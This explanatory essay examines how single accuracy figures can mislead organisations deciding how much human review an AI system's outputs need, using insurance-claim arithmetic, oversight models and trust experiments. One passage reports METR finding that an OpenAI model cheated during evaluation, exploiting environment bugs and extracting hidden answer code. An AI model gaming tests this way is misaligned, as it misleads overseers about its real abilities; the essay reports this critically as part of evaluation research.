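# Headline accuracy figures and decisions about how much human review an AI system needs

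## What a headline figure is and what it means to staff human review

Organisations that use AI systems to sort insurance claims, read medical scans or write software usually also use human review, in which a person checks an output, before or after it takes effect, and can change it. The review rate is the share of outputs that a person checks. Whoever sets that rate often has little information except a headline figure, a single number summarising the system's performance over all the cases in a test.

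An insurance office has twelve people who read every incoming claim. A supplier tells the manager that its system decides claims with 97% accuracy, and she must choose how many of the twelve to keep as reviewers. If the office handles 10,000 claims a month and the figure holds there, about 300 decisions a month will be wrong. How many reviewers those errors justify depends on what a wrong decision costs, what a check costs and how many of the errors a reviewer would catch. These quantities determine the break-even error rate, above which checking a case saves more than it costs. In some fields, the law also requires human oversight regardless of accuracy. The manager can't learn any of this from the 97% figure. If she relies on it alone, she may keep too few reviewers. If she discounts a sound figure, she may pay people to re-read thousands of correct decisions. Which mistake is more common,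 and whether people make it less often once they know where a system fails, are empirical questions.

### From a test set to a percentage

To produce the figure, a developer runs the system on a test set, which is a collection of cases with known right answers, and counts the matches. If the system gets 970 of 1,000 test claims right, its accuracy is 97%. The figure the supplier gives users is the stated accuracy, and the impression users form from the outputs they see in daily work is the observed accuracy. These can differ, partly because live claims differ from test claims and partly because users seldom find out whether a given decision was right.

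A test covers a limited number of cases, so the percentage depends to some extent on chance. An interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far off chance could have made it. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for 970 right answers out of 1,000 runs from about 96% to 98%. For 97 right out of 100, it runs from about 92% to 99%. The supplier could print "97% accurate" in both cases, but with the smaller test the manager should be ready for about 100 to more than 800 wrong decisions a month.

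The figure is also an average, so very different systems can have the same one. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 test claims were routine and 100 were unusual, and that the system got 891 of the routine claims and 79 of the unusual ones right, which again makes 970. The error rate is 1% on routine claims and 21% on unusual ones, so 21 of the 30 errors come from a tenth of the claims. A breakdown gives separate results like these for kinds of case, groups of people, conditions or types of error. A manager who had this one could put most of her reviewers on the unusual claims. The mix of claims can also shift over time. If a storm raises the share of unusual claims from 10% to 30%, the same system's accuracy falls to 93%, and the errors in every thousand claims rise from 30 to 70.

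An AI system's success rate can vary widely between kinds of work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work over many steps, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A breakdown by kind of work put the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the software that runs trained models. The breakdown may not cover the same tasks as the 46% figure. Still, a research lead who planned review around 46% would overestimate failures in the monitoring work and underestimate them in the code.

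An overall score can rank two systems in the wrong order for a particular job. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks the index down by subject, and the order reverses on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra scores 164.

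Common sense is a poor guide to where an AI system will make mistakes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged". Leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in an image. A manager who assumes that the system will fail on the claims her own staff find hard may therefore have reviewers check the wrong ones. Some systems print beside each output their own estimate of the chance that it is right. These estimates could direct reviewers to individual doubtful claims, provided they are reliable.

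Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Refusing a valid claim counts the same as paying a false one, and a £20 mistake counts the same as a £200,000 one.

### When the thing sought is rare

The share of outputs that are correct is most misleading when a system is looking for something uncommon. Suppose an office wants a system to find fraud, and 100 of its 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A program that never flags anything is right about the 9,900 honest claims, so it scores 99% while finding no fraud. A detector that catches 80 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones scores lower, at about 97.8%.

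| | Program that never flags | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims found (of 100) | 0 | 80 |
| Honest claims wrongly flagged (of 9,900) | 0 | 198 |
| Correct outputs (of 10,000) | 9,900 | 9,782 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.8% |

The useless program has higher accuracy than the detector. The detector's 97.8% is also a poor description of how it handles either the claims it flags or the claims it passes. It flags 278 claims, of which 80, or 29%, are fraudulent. A reviewer who believed every flag because the system is "97.8% accurate" would be wrong about seven times in ten. Of the 9,722 claims it passes, 20 are fraudulent, or roughly one in 490. Reviewers who look only at flagged claims will miss all 20. To find them, someone has to sample the passed claims, and a manager who plans staffing from the number of flags will not have budgeted for that.

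### A figure that changes with its definition

People in the claims office mostly agree on what a correct decision is, but evaluators of systems that carry out long tasks have to decide for themselves what counts as correct. Their choice can change the headline figure more than twentyfold.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises each model's performance as a time horizon. This is the length of task that the model is expected to complete with a 50% chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR estimates how long experts take on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly by timing them. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human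 time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, but people often mistake it for how long the model can work unattended.

A model's success rate can differ widely between tasks near its horizon, even though the average is about 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer can use this difference only if they can tell which tasks are which, and the average doesn't show that.

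In June 2026, METR reported on its pre-release testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (METR, 2026). It detected more cheating from this model than from any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The estimate was 71 hours when METR discarded the cheating attempts and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

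The 95% intervals cover chance variation in a finite test, but not the choice of what to count as success. The interval for the 11.3-hour estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates. The interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several of its long tasks. Someone deciding how much human review a system needs has good reason to prefer METR's usual rule, since reviewers are there to catch work that passes the automatic checks without doing the task. That person would also want the rate of cheating, which none of the three figures includes.

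METR revises its numbers. In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models neared the limit of what the tasks could measure. By early September 2026, METR had put no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on its running list of time horizons. It warned there that values above 16 hours, which include two of the three estimates from June, were unreliable.

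In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a new round of METR's evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. For example, they designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A horizon from the enlarged set of tasks would not be directly comparable with the June estimates, so anyone who quotes the June estimates should give their date.

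Even a careful test figure may be a poor guide to performance in daily use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that AI systems reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasters extrapolate horizons 33 and 41 times as long from test results. These multiples are rough, because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself and part of the gap comes from the human timings. METR's experts have little context for each task, and an insider may be up to ten times as fast. Much of the gap remains after allowing for this. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

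### Checking an output and staffing a review team

A headline figure could influence both how hard an individual checks the output in front of her and how many people an organisation assigns to checking, which affects how many outputs anyone looks at. One office might cut its reviewers from twelve to three who each read with full care. Another might keep all twelve and have them approve everything, which would give it the higher review rate on paper.

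Most experiments measure an individual's decisions. Typically a researcher tells participants a system's stated accuracy, shows them a series of cases with the system's advice and counts how often they follow it. This measures reliance, which means acting on a system's output. Reliance is appropriate when the output is right and is over-reliance when it is wrong. Participants do not hire or dismiss anyone, so applying these results to how managers staff a team is an inference. It is somewhat plausible because a manager and a participant may form the same belief about a system from the same number. But a manager does not see individual cases, takes longer to decide, has a budget to meet and must defend the choice to colleagues. These differences might weaken or strengthen the figure's effect.

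Automation researchers describe two ways an individual's checking goes wrong. Automation bias is giving an automated system's output more weight than other available evidence warrants, as when a claims reviewer reads a police report that contradicts the system but still sides with the system. Complacency is monitoring the system less often than its risk of failure warrants, as when the reviewer never opens the police report.

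Both can lead to errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, the person misses what the system missed, as when a reviewer pays a fraudulent claim that the system didn't flag. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer refuses an honest claim because the system flagged it. Definitions of omission vary. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes it as failure to act on an accurate signal, which would also include a reviewer ignoring a correct flag.

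To call someone complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how much monitoring is enough. Merritt and colleagues summarise most definitions as having three parts: a person monitors an automated system, the person does so less often than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. Some researchers object that the third part makes the idea circular, because complacency then exists only where something has already gone wrong. They prefer to compare actual monitoring with an optimal rate. This comparison is more useful for staffing, since an office that checks too little runs a risk even in months when nothing happens. By this standard, a low review rate alone does not prove complacency, because little checking may be the right amount if a system hardly ever fails and its failures do little harm.

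Merritt and colleagues also report that complacency is more likely when people work with highly reliable systems. In one experiment they describe, this held only when operators had several tasks; when they had a single task, the system's reliability made no difference to their complacency. Such studies vary how reliable a system is, rather than what operators are told about it. They also concern one person's attention, as does Merritt and colleagues' own survey, in which 475 people online said how often they would monitor automated systems in imagined situations with a heavy workload.

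The finding about competing tasks suggests that the two decisions may be linked, though this is only a conjecture. A manager who cuts her team because of a high figure leaves more work for each remaining reviewer, and those operators grew complacent about a reliable system when they had competing tasks.

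## The theory of how much checking is worth doing

A check costs much the same whether or not the output turns out to be wrong. It brings a benefit only when the output is wrong, the reviewer notices and the correction prevents some harm. The claims manager should therefore send a case to a reviewer when

error probability × chance that the reviewer catches the error × harm avoided > cost of the check.

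The break-even error rate is the cost of a check divided by the product of the catch rate and the harm from a wrong decision. If a check takes $4 of a reviewer's time, a wrong decision does $100 of harm and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they look at, the break-even rate is $4 ÷ (0.8 × $100), or 5%.

### The average and the breakdown

A manager who has only the 97% figure should check nothing, because at a 3% error rate the average check would cost $4 and prevent $2.40 of harm. Over a month of 10,000 claims, checking everything would cost $16,000 more than the harm it prevented.

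The earlier breakdown into routine and unusual claims leads to a different decision. It scales up to 9,000 routine claims a month with a 1% error rate and 1,000 unusual, or hard, claims with a 21% error rate.

| | All 10,000 claims | 9,000 routine claims | 1,000 hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| Cost of checking every claim | $40,000 | $36,000 | $4,000 |
| Errors caught | 240 | 72 | 168 |
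| Harm avoided | $24,000 | $7,200 | $16,800 |
| Net gain | −$16,000 | −$28,800 | +$12,800 |

Checking only the hard claims gains $12,800 and takes a tenth of the work of checking every claim. The 97% figure is accurate, but it leads to the wrong decision because the average error rate, like the rate for routine claims, is below the break-even rate, while the rate for hard claims is above it.

The same mistake can produce too much checking. If a wrong decision did $250 of harm, the break-even error rate would be 2%, and a manager who knew only the 3% average would check everything. That would gain $20,000, while checking only the hard claims would gain $38,000, so she would waste $18,000 re-reading routine claims. This arithmetic gives no reason to expect a headline figure to lead to too little review rather than too much.

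Even when staff can tell in advance which claims are hard, separate error rates for routine and hard claims change the decision only if one rate is above the break-even rate and the other is below it. If the system were wrong on 2.9% of routine claims and 4% of hard ones, both rates would be below break-even, and the manager would check neither group, the same decision as one based on the average.

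### The harm and the catch rate

The manager may know less about the other quantities in the rule than about the system's accuracy. The manager also has to decide whose harm to count. If a wrong decision costs the office $20 and the claimant $80, an office that counts only its own losses has a break-even rate of 25% and will leave even the hard claims unchecked. The break-even rate also rises, from 5% to 8.3%, if reviewers look at a claim after the money has gone out and the office can recover only $60 of every $100.

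The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on how carefully they look. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into verifying an AI system's output. With no effort the worker detects no errors, and each additional unit of effort raises the chance of detection by less than the one before. A manager therefore has to decide how thorough the checks should be as well as which cases to check.

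Suppose the first dollar of a reviewer's time catches 33% of errors, the second another 22%, the third 15% and the fourth 10%, for a total of 80% for $4. If returns keep diminishing at that rate, it is best to spend about $5.30 on each hard claim. Reviewers would then catch 88% of the errors, and the net gain would rise from $12,800 to about $13,200. On routine claims, even a brief look costs more than it saves. At the average error rate of 3%, spending about 47 cents on a glance would just pay for itself. A $4 check breaks even at an error rate of 5%, but a quick look can be worthwhile at rates down to about 2.5%.

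The simple rule leaves out the right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions they review, the break-even rate for a $4 check rises from 5% to about 6.2%. The hard claims are still well worth checking, for a gain of about $12,000.

### When the test was small

The examples so far assume that the error rates are known exactly. Suppose instead that the 97% comes from the smaller test, with three errors in 100 claims. The 95% interval for the error rate is then about 1.0% to 8.5% by the Wilson formula, which works reasonably well when errors are few. That range includes the break-even rate of 5%, so checking all 10,000 claims could lose $32,000 if the error rate is 1% or gain $28,000 if it is 8.5%.

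If each error does the same harm, the expected gain from a check is $80 × the error rate − $4. This is a straight line, so possible error rates above and below the average offset one another, and only the average affects the decision. The manager's uncertainty about the error rate is therefore not in itself a reason to check everything until she knows more.

That average need not be exactly 3%. A manager who considered every error rate equally likely before the test should, after three errors in 100, expect a rate of 4/102, or 3.9%. Checking nothing is still the better bet, but she should put the chance that the true rate exceeds 5%, which would make it the wrong choice, at about one in four.

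With a very small test, the correction to the average can reverse the decision. If ten test claims contain no errors, the supplier can truthfully advertise 100% accuracy, but the same manager should expect an error rate of 1/12, or 8.3%, and so should check. A manager with good earlier evidence about similar systems would start from a different assumption and might not need to check.

When losses grow faster than errors, the width of the interval can change the decision even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the error rate is 2% and a 20% chance that it is 7%, which averages 3%. With $100 of harm per error, checking nothing has an expected cost of $30,000 a month. Checking everything costs $46,000, including $40,000 for reviewers' time and $6,000 from the errors they miss. Now suppose a regulator fines the office $100,000 if more than 500 wrong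 decisions reach customers in a month. Without checking, the 20% chance of about 700 errors raises the expected cost by $20,000 to $50,000, so checking everything becomes cheaper. If the manager knew that the rate was exactly 3%, she would not expect a fine and would check nothing.

Uncertainty about the error rate also matters when she can buy more data. Without the fine, but with the same two possible error rates, discovering that the rate was 7% would be worth $16,000 a month, because she would start checking. The chance of that is 20%, so the information is worth up to $3,200 for the first month. Checking a random 500 claims would cost $2,000 and recover about $1,200 in caught errors. Reviewers would find around eight errors if the rate were 2% and around 28 if it were 7%, so she would rarely confuse the two. The sample would pay for itself within a month, even though the average check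 in it would lose money.

An office that checks none of its AI system's output gets no information about the system's quality. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because they explore too little and the cases they verify give them a skewed picture of its quality.

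### What a flawless test rules out

When a test of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This shortcut is called the rule of three. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n.

A hundred flawless cases are therefore consistent with an error rate of nearly 3%. A supplier needs about 60 flawless cases to bring the limit down to the claims office's break-even rate of 5%. If an error did $10,000 of harm, the break-even rate would fall to 0.05% and the supplier would need about 6,000. The result is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower.

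The rule applies separately to each kind of case. If only ten of the 100 test claims were hard, the manager learns little about hard claims from a perfect score. With ten cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 30% on the error rate, and the exact calculation gives 26%.

Splitting a small test into groups leaves fewer claims in each group, but it can still settle a decision. Suppose the three errors in 100 consist of two among ten hard claims and one among 90 routine ones. The interval for the hard claims is very wide, from about 6% to 51%, but all of it lies above the break-even rate, so the manager should check them. The interval for the routine claims runs from 0.2% to 6.0%, which includes the break-even rate, so the test still doesn't show whether she should check those.

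### A reviewer who decides whether to look

A manager can set a review rate, but the reviewer decides how much of each file to read. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which reports a field experiment with recruiters, includes a model of that choice.

A recruiter must decide whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or poor. Before seeing any advice, she thinks the candidate is good with probability p. An AI system then gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have probability density a·sᵃ⁻¹, which favours high scores, and poor candidates' scores have the mirror-image density a·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹, where a is the system's precision. When a = 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the system is useless. As a grows towards infinity, the score comes closer to distinguishing good candidates from poor ones perfectly.

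The recruiter updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(good | s) = p·sᵃ⁻¹ ÷ [p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹].

A more precise system makes her surer. The same high score raises her estimate further, and the same low score lowers it further.

She can now follow the system or study the application herself. A right decision is worth 1 to her. Studying always produces the right decision but subtracts C, a number between 0 and ½, so it is worth 1 − C. If she follows the system, her chance of being right is the larger of P(good | s) and 1 − P(good | s). She therefore studies the application only when P(good | s) lies between C and 1 − C. With C = 0.1, she studies it unless she is already at least 90% sure of the right decision.

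Dell'Acqua's first theorem is that a recruiter and an AI system can make less accurate decisions together when the system is more precise. The recruiter is always right if the system is useless, because she studies every application, and if it is perfect, because she studies none and follows its advice. At any precision in between, she follows some wrong advice, so joint accuracy falls and then recovers as precision rises.

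This example uses even prior odds (p = ½) and C = 0.1. The system's own accuracy, meaning how often its score falls on the right side of one half, is 1 − (½)ᵃ, or 75% at a = 2. At this precision, the recruiter's estimate equals the score, so she looks whenever the score is between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of the time. She follows the system in the other 20% of cases, and it is wrong in 5% of those, so the pair makes errors in 1% of all cases. The table gives results for this precision and two others. All these percentages are calculated here from the model's equations and are not results from the paper.

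| System's accuracy | Cases the recruiter studies | Error rate in the other cases | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (a = 2) | 80% | 5.0% | 99.0% |
| 85% (a ≈ 2.74) | 49% | 3.1% | 98.4% |
| 94% (a = 4) | 20% | 1.4% | 98.9% |

As precision rises, each piece of advice the reviewer accepts unread is less likely to be wrong, but she accepts more of it unread. Between 75% and 85%, the growth in unread cases outweighs the fall in their error rate, so the combined performance of reviewer and system gets worse. It is lowest at a system accuracy of about 86%, and above roughly 95% it is higher than with the 75% system.

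The dip is only 0.6 percentage points, and the recruiter's time also matters. With 0.1 subtracted for each case she studies, the average payoff per case is 0.910 with the 75% system, 0.935 with the 85% system and 0.969 with the 94% system. An employer who weighs her time and accuracy as she does should want the better system. The theorem describes a problem for an employer who cares more about wrong decisions than she does.

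The fall in accuracy also depends on how often people would read claims without the system. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent and C is still 0.1. A reviewer with no system is 99% sure that any claim is honest, so she reads none. A system that makes some claims look suspicious can only improve her accuracy.

### When the reviewer has the wrong figure in mind

In the calculation above, the recruiter knows exactly how good the system is. Dell'Acqua's second theorem concerns algorithm aversion, which he models as a belief that the system is less precise than it is. A recruiter with that belief is less sure after seeing any given score, so she studies more applications. Because studying always gives the right answer, the extra studying never makes her final decisions less accurate and sometimes makes them more accurate.

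A headline figure can mislead in the other direction. On hard claims the system in the claims office is 79% accurate, and a reviewer who has heard only "97%" may assume that figure for every claim in front of her. Under the same assumptions as before, with p = ½ and C = 0.1, the model gives these results, again as a calculation and not a finding:

| System's accuracy | Accuracy the reviewer assumes | Cases studied | Joint accuracy | Payoff after effort |
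|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 79% | 69% | 98.7% | 0.918 |
| 79% | 97% | 25% | 89.5% | 0.870 |
| 97% | 97% | 9% | 99.4% | 0.984 |
| 97% | 79% | 45% | 99.99% | 0.955 |

Overrating the system lowers the reviewer's accuracy by nine percentage points, many times the dip in the first theorem. She would do better with no system at all, since studying every case would give her an accuracy of 0.9. Underrating a good system makes her almost infallible, but she reads five times as many cases as she needs to.

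Qi and Wang find a similar asymmetry with a different model, in which a worker divides limited capacity among projects, so effort saved on one can go into completing another. If the worker judges the AI system's capability correctly, total output rises as the system improves. This result differs from the dip in joint accuracy above partly because Qi and Wang count the extra projects. If the worker overrates the system, effort per project can fall so far that a better system lowers total output over some range. If the worker underrates it, output still rises but more slowly.

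The firm can even benefit when workers underrate the AI system. In the model, the firm pays for each use of the system, and workers who don't bear that cost take on too many projects and put too little effort into each. Workers who distrust the system do fewer projects more carefully, which partly corrects this, so giving them an accurate figure might reduce profit. When workers overrate the system, correcting their belief is particularly valuable. The theory therefore gives a manager more reason to worry about an inflated figure than a deflated one, but only experiments can establish how often people hold inflated beliefs.

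### When looking harder does not give the right answer

In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter is always right when she makes an effort. He acknowledges that this is a simplification and that it excludes an overconfident person who overrules a system better than herself. If she could make an effort and still be wrong, he expects that joint accuracy would follow a J instead of a U as the system improves, with a smaller dip and then a long rise.

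A calculation supports him. Suppose the recruiter gets the right answer 90% of the time when she studies an application, and ignores the score once she starts reading. With C = 0.1, she now reads an application only when she is less than 80% sure. Joint accuracy is 90% with a useless system and dips to about 89.5% when the system is right about 69% of the time. It rises to 92.7% with a system that is 85% accurate and 96.6% with one that is 94% accurate. Better systems now raise joint accuracy considerably over the range where they lowered it in the original model.

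The second theorem holds up less well. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the joint accuracy of a person and an AI system when both make mistakes. The pair is right when both are right, when the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and when the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time and a system is right 97% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she accepts half of the correct advice that contradicts her and a fifth of the wrong advice, the pair is right 89% of the time, so it would be better to let the system decide alone. If she accepts 95% of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice, the pair is right 97.2% of the time. She accepts a much larger share of the wrong advice, but there is so little of it that accepting more correct advice makes a bigger difference.

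People sometimes replace good advice with worse answers of their own. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants knew that the AI recommendations were 85% accurate. One treatment made them follow the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often and lowered their performance by 2.7 points, which suggests that the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. Longer decisions also tended to be less accurate. This may be because people take longer over difficult cases, but it doesn't support the idea that effort guarantees a right answer.

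Distrust of the system makes decisions more accurate only when the checker is good at the cases she chooses to check. A claims reviewer who has documents the system lacked may come close to meeting Dell'Acqua's assumption, but someone who judges the same image as the system, only less skillfully, does not.

### What a second look costs

The first theorem also depends on an assumption about how burdensome effort is. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove an apparently opposite result. They show that when a decision depends on which of two states is true, such as whether a candidate is good or poor, AI advice never lowers the expected quality of the final decision. Like Dell'Acqua, they leave the burden of effort out of their measure of quality because, they argue, the decision-maker often bears it privately.

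The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions about the cost of information. For Chen and colleagues, the cost of an inquiry depends on how much uncertainty it is expected to remove, and the person can learn as much or as little as she likes. Someone who is already 95% sure can settle the rest at little cost. For the recruiter, a second look has the same cost, C, however sure she is, so beyond some point it is not worth taking and she stops abruptly. Reading a claims file from beginning to end is closer to the fixed-cost case, because it takes the same time whatever the reviewer believed when she opened it. If the system's advice lets her go straight to one doubtful receipt, Chen and colleagues' assumption fits better.

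With three possible states, advice can do harm even under the more forgiving assumptions about how much effort checking takes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a clinician deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment would help a little if the patient is at low risk (a 30% chance), help a lot if the patient is severely ill (10%), and do harm otherwise (60%). Without advice, the clinician orders tests. Advice can make the clinician sure enough to stop testing, even though the tests would have helped with the final decision. With four states that have different stakes, advice can also shift attention away from the distinctions that matter most.

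In problems of this sort, decisions can first get worse and then better as the advice becomes more informative, as in the first theorem. Many office decisions have more than two possible states. An insurance claim, for example, may be valid, inflated, fraudulent or sent to the wrong insurer, and a reviewer whom the system has reassured about fraud may stop checking before she notices that another company should be paying.

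### Who bears the cost of checking

A reviewer can know a system's accuracy exactly and still check less than her employer would like. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a reviewer who gains a reward for a right answer, suffers a penalty for a wrong one and finds it an effort to work out her own answer. She accepts the system's advice whenever its chance of being right exceeds her own minus a discount. The discount is the dollar value she puts on that effort divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. If she gains $10 for being right, loses $10 for being wrong and values her effort at $2, the discount is ten percentage points. She will then follow a system that is right 82% of the time even if she would be right 90% of the time on her own.

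Better reporting of accuracy would not change her behaviour, because she is not mistaken about accuracy. Paying her more for right answers would change it, but this becomes expensive as systems improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the finished work, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI system approaches perfection. It builds on a narrower result by Bastani and Cachon.

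When an AI system is very accurate, a careful reviewer seldom makes a visible difference, so a bonus for correct final decisions must be large to make checking worthwhile for her. Suppose a check takes effort she values at $1 and catches 80% of errors. On hard claims, where 21% of outputs are wrong, a bonus of about $6 per correct final decision is enough. The bonus has to be $125 if 1% of outputs are wrong, and $1,250 if one in a thousand is wrong. An employer who wants checks on a very accurate system therefore needs to pay reviewers for something other than the accuracy of the result.

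### Whether less checking is a mistake

The break-even rule supports the earlier point that a low review rate does not by itself prove complacency. The human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki defended reduced checking in a similar way, drawing on theories of optimal sampling. Those theories concern how often an operator with limited attention and many instruments should look at each one. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their objection that the word "complacency" blames operators for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault.

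*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes engineering models of monitoring based on the same principle, in which how much people attend to a piece of information depends on its expected value and on the time and effort needed to get it. Some theorists infer that it is adaptive to verify a system less when it has been reliable in the past. Checking less saves time and reduces workload, but it also means that people accept the system's rare errors without question.

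Checking a system has a greater downside when the operator must neglect another task to do it. This could explain why, in the experiment mentioned earlier, a reliable system made operators complacent only when they had several tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, also links complacency to competing tasks. This pattern is consistent with operators dividing their limited attention sensibly, but also with operators lapsing under pressure.

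Missed errors don't prove that anyone checked too little. In the 10,000-claim example, the best plan is to check only the hard claims, and it still lets 132 errors through. Ninety are in routine claims that weren't worth reviewing, and 42 are in hard claims that reviewers read and misjudged. An investigator who started from one of the 90 would find a wrong decision that no one had reviewed, and might call the office complacent even though it had followed the best plan.

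*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the different ways people could divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This is consistent with the break-even rule when both failure rates are on the same side of the threshold. If checking takes little effort and failures do serious harm, an operator should check every time at a 20% error rate and also at 40%, so checking the more reliable system less often would be a mistake.

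Applying the model to earlier experimental data showed that people working with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

The defence of reduced checking also assumes that people have a fair idea of the risk. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance describes, proposes that instead of labelling someone "complacent", we ask whether she perceived the risk and, if so, whether she accepted it. A more informative accuracy figure could help someone who had misjudged the risk, but it would do little for someone who knew the risk and had decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble.

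Experience can mislead people about risk, as it did on a British railway in May 2015. A track team walked back from its work site with trains still running, and nothing happened. After lunch the team assumed it could safely do so again, and had a near miss with a train. On its own, one uneventful walk rules out only a risk above 95%, at 95% confidence.

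## Laboratory experiments that change the stated accuracy

People may follow a 95% accurate system more closely than a less accurate one because they have read the number, or because its advice looks right. An experimenter can separate these effects by changing the stated accuracy and keeping the advice the same. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) did this in three experiments with 3,793 people, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*.

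### The same advice with different figures

In the first experiment, 1,994 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, predicted whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For each of forty cases, a worker read about the two people, including how one had rated the other for qualities such as sincerity and ambition, and made a prediction. She then saw a model's prediction and could keep or change her answer. The researchers told some workers nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set, repeating the figure beside every prediction.

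All four figures were true. The researchers had built four models that scored those percentages on 500 test cases. The experiment used forty cases on which all four models gave the same answers, so every worker saw identical advice. After the first twenty cases, a screen showed each worker her own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

The researchers used two measures of how often people followed the model. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the worker changed to the model's answer. The switch fraction is the better measure of influence, because a worker who ignores the model completely will still sometimes give the same answer.

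Before they saw the score screen, workers told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than workers told 60% or 70% or given no figure. Workers within each of these two groups behaved similarly, so stating 70% had much the same effect as stating no figure. Some workers also earned ten cents for each correct final answer, which could add $4 to a flat fee of $1.50, but this bonus had no detectable effect.

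### How large the effect was

The researchers expressed the size of the effect as η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in a measure that goes with one factor:

η² = variation between group averages ÷ total variation among individuals,

where variation is the sum of squared distances from the overall average. For the switch fraction, η² was 0.061 before the score screen. The stated accuracy thus accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched, and the rest came from other sources, such as temperament, skill and luck. After the screen, η² fell to 0.014. The values for the agreement fraction were lower, at 0.036 and then 0.007. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one.

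Suppose there are only two equal groups, one with a high figure and one with a low figure, and their switch fractions follow bell curves. If η² is 0.061, a random member of the high-figure group will switch more often than a random member of the low-figure group about 64% of the time. If η² is 0.014, the chance is about 57%. It would be 50% if the figure made no difference.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the same results in percentages. When people saw no accuracy figure, they agreed with the model in about 75% of final decisions and switched to its answer in about 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed. When they saw a figure of 90% or 95%, agreement rose to about 80%.

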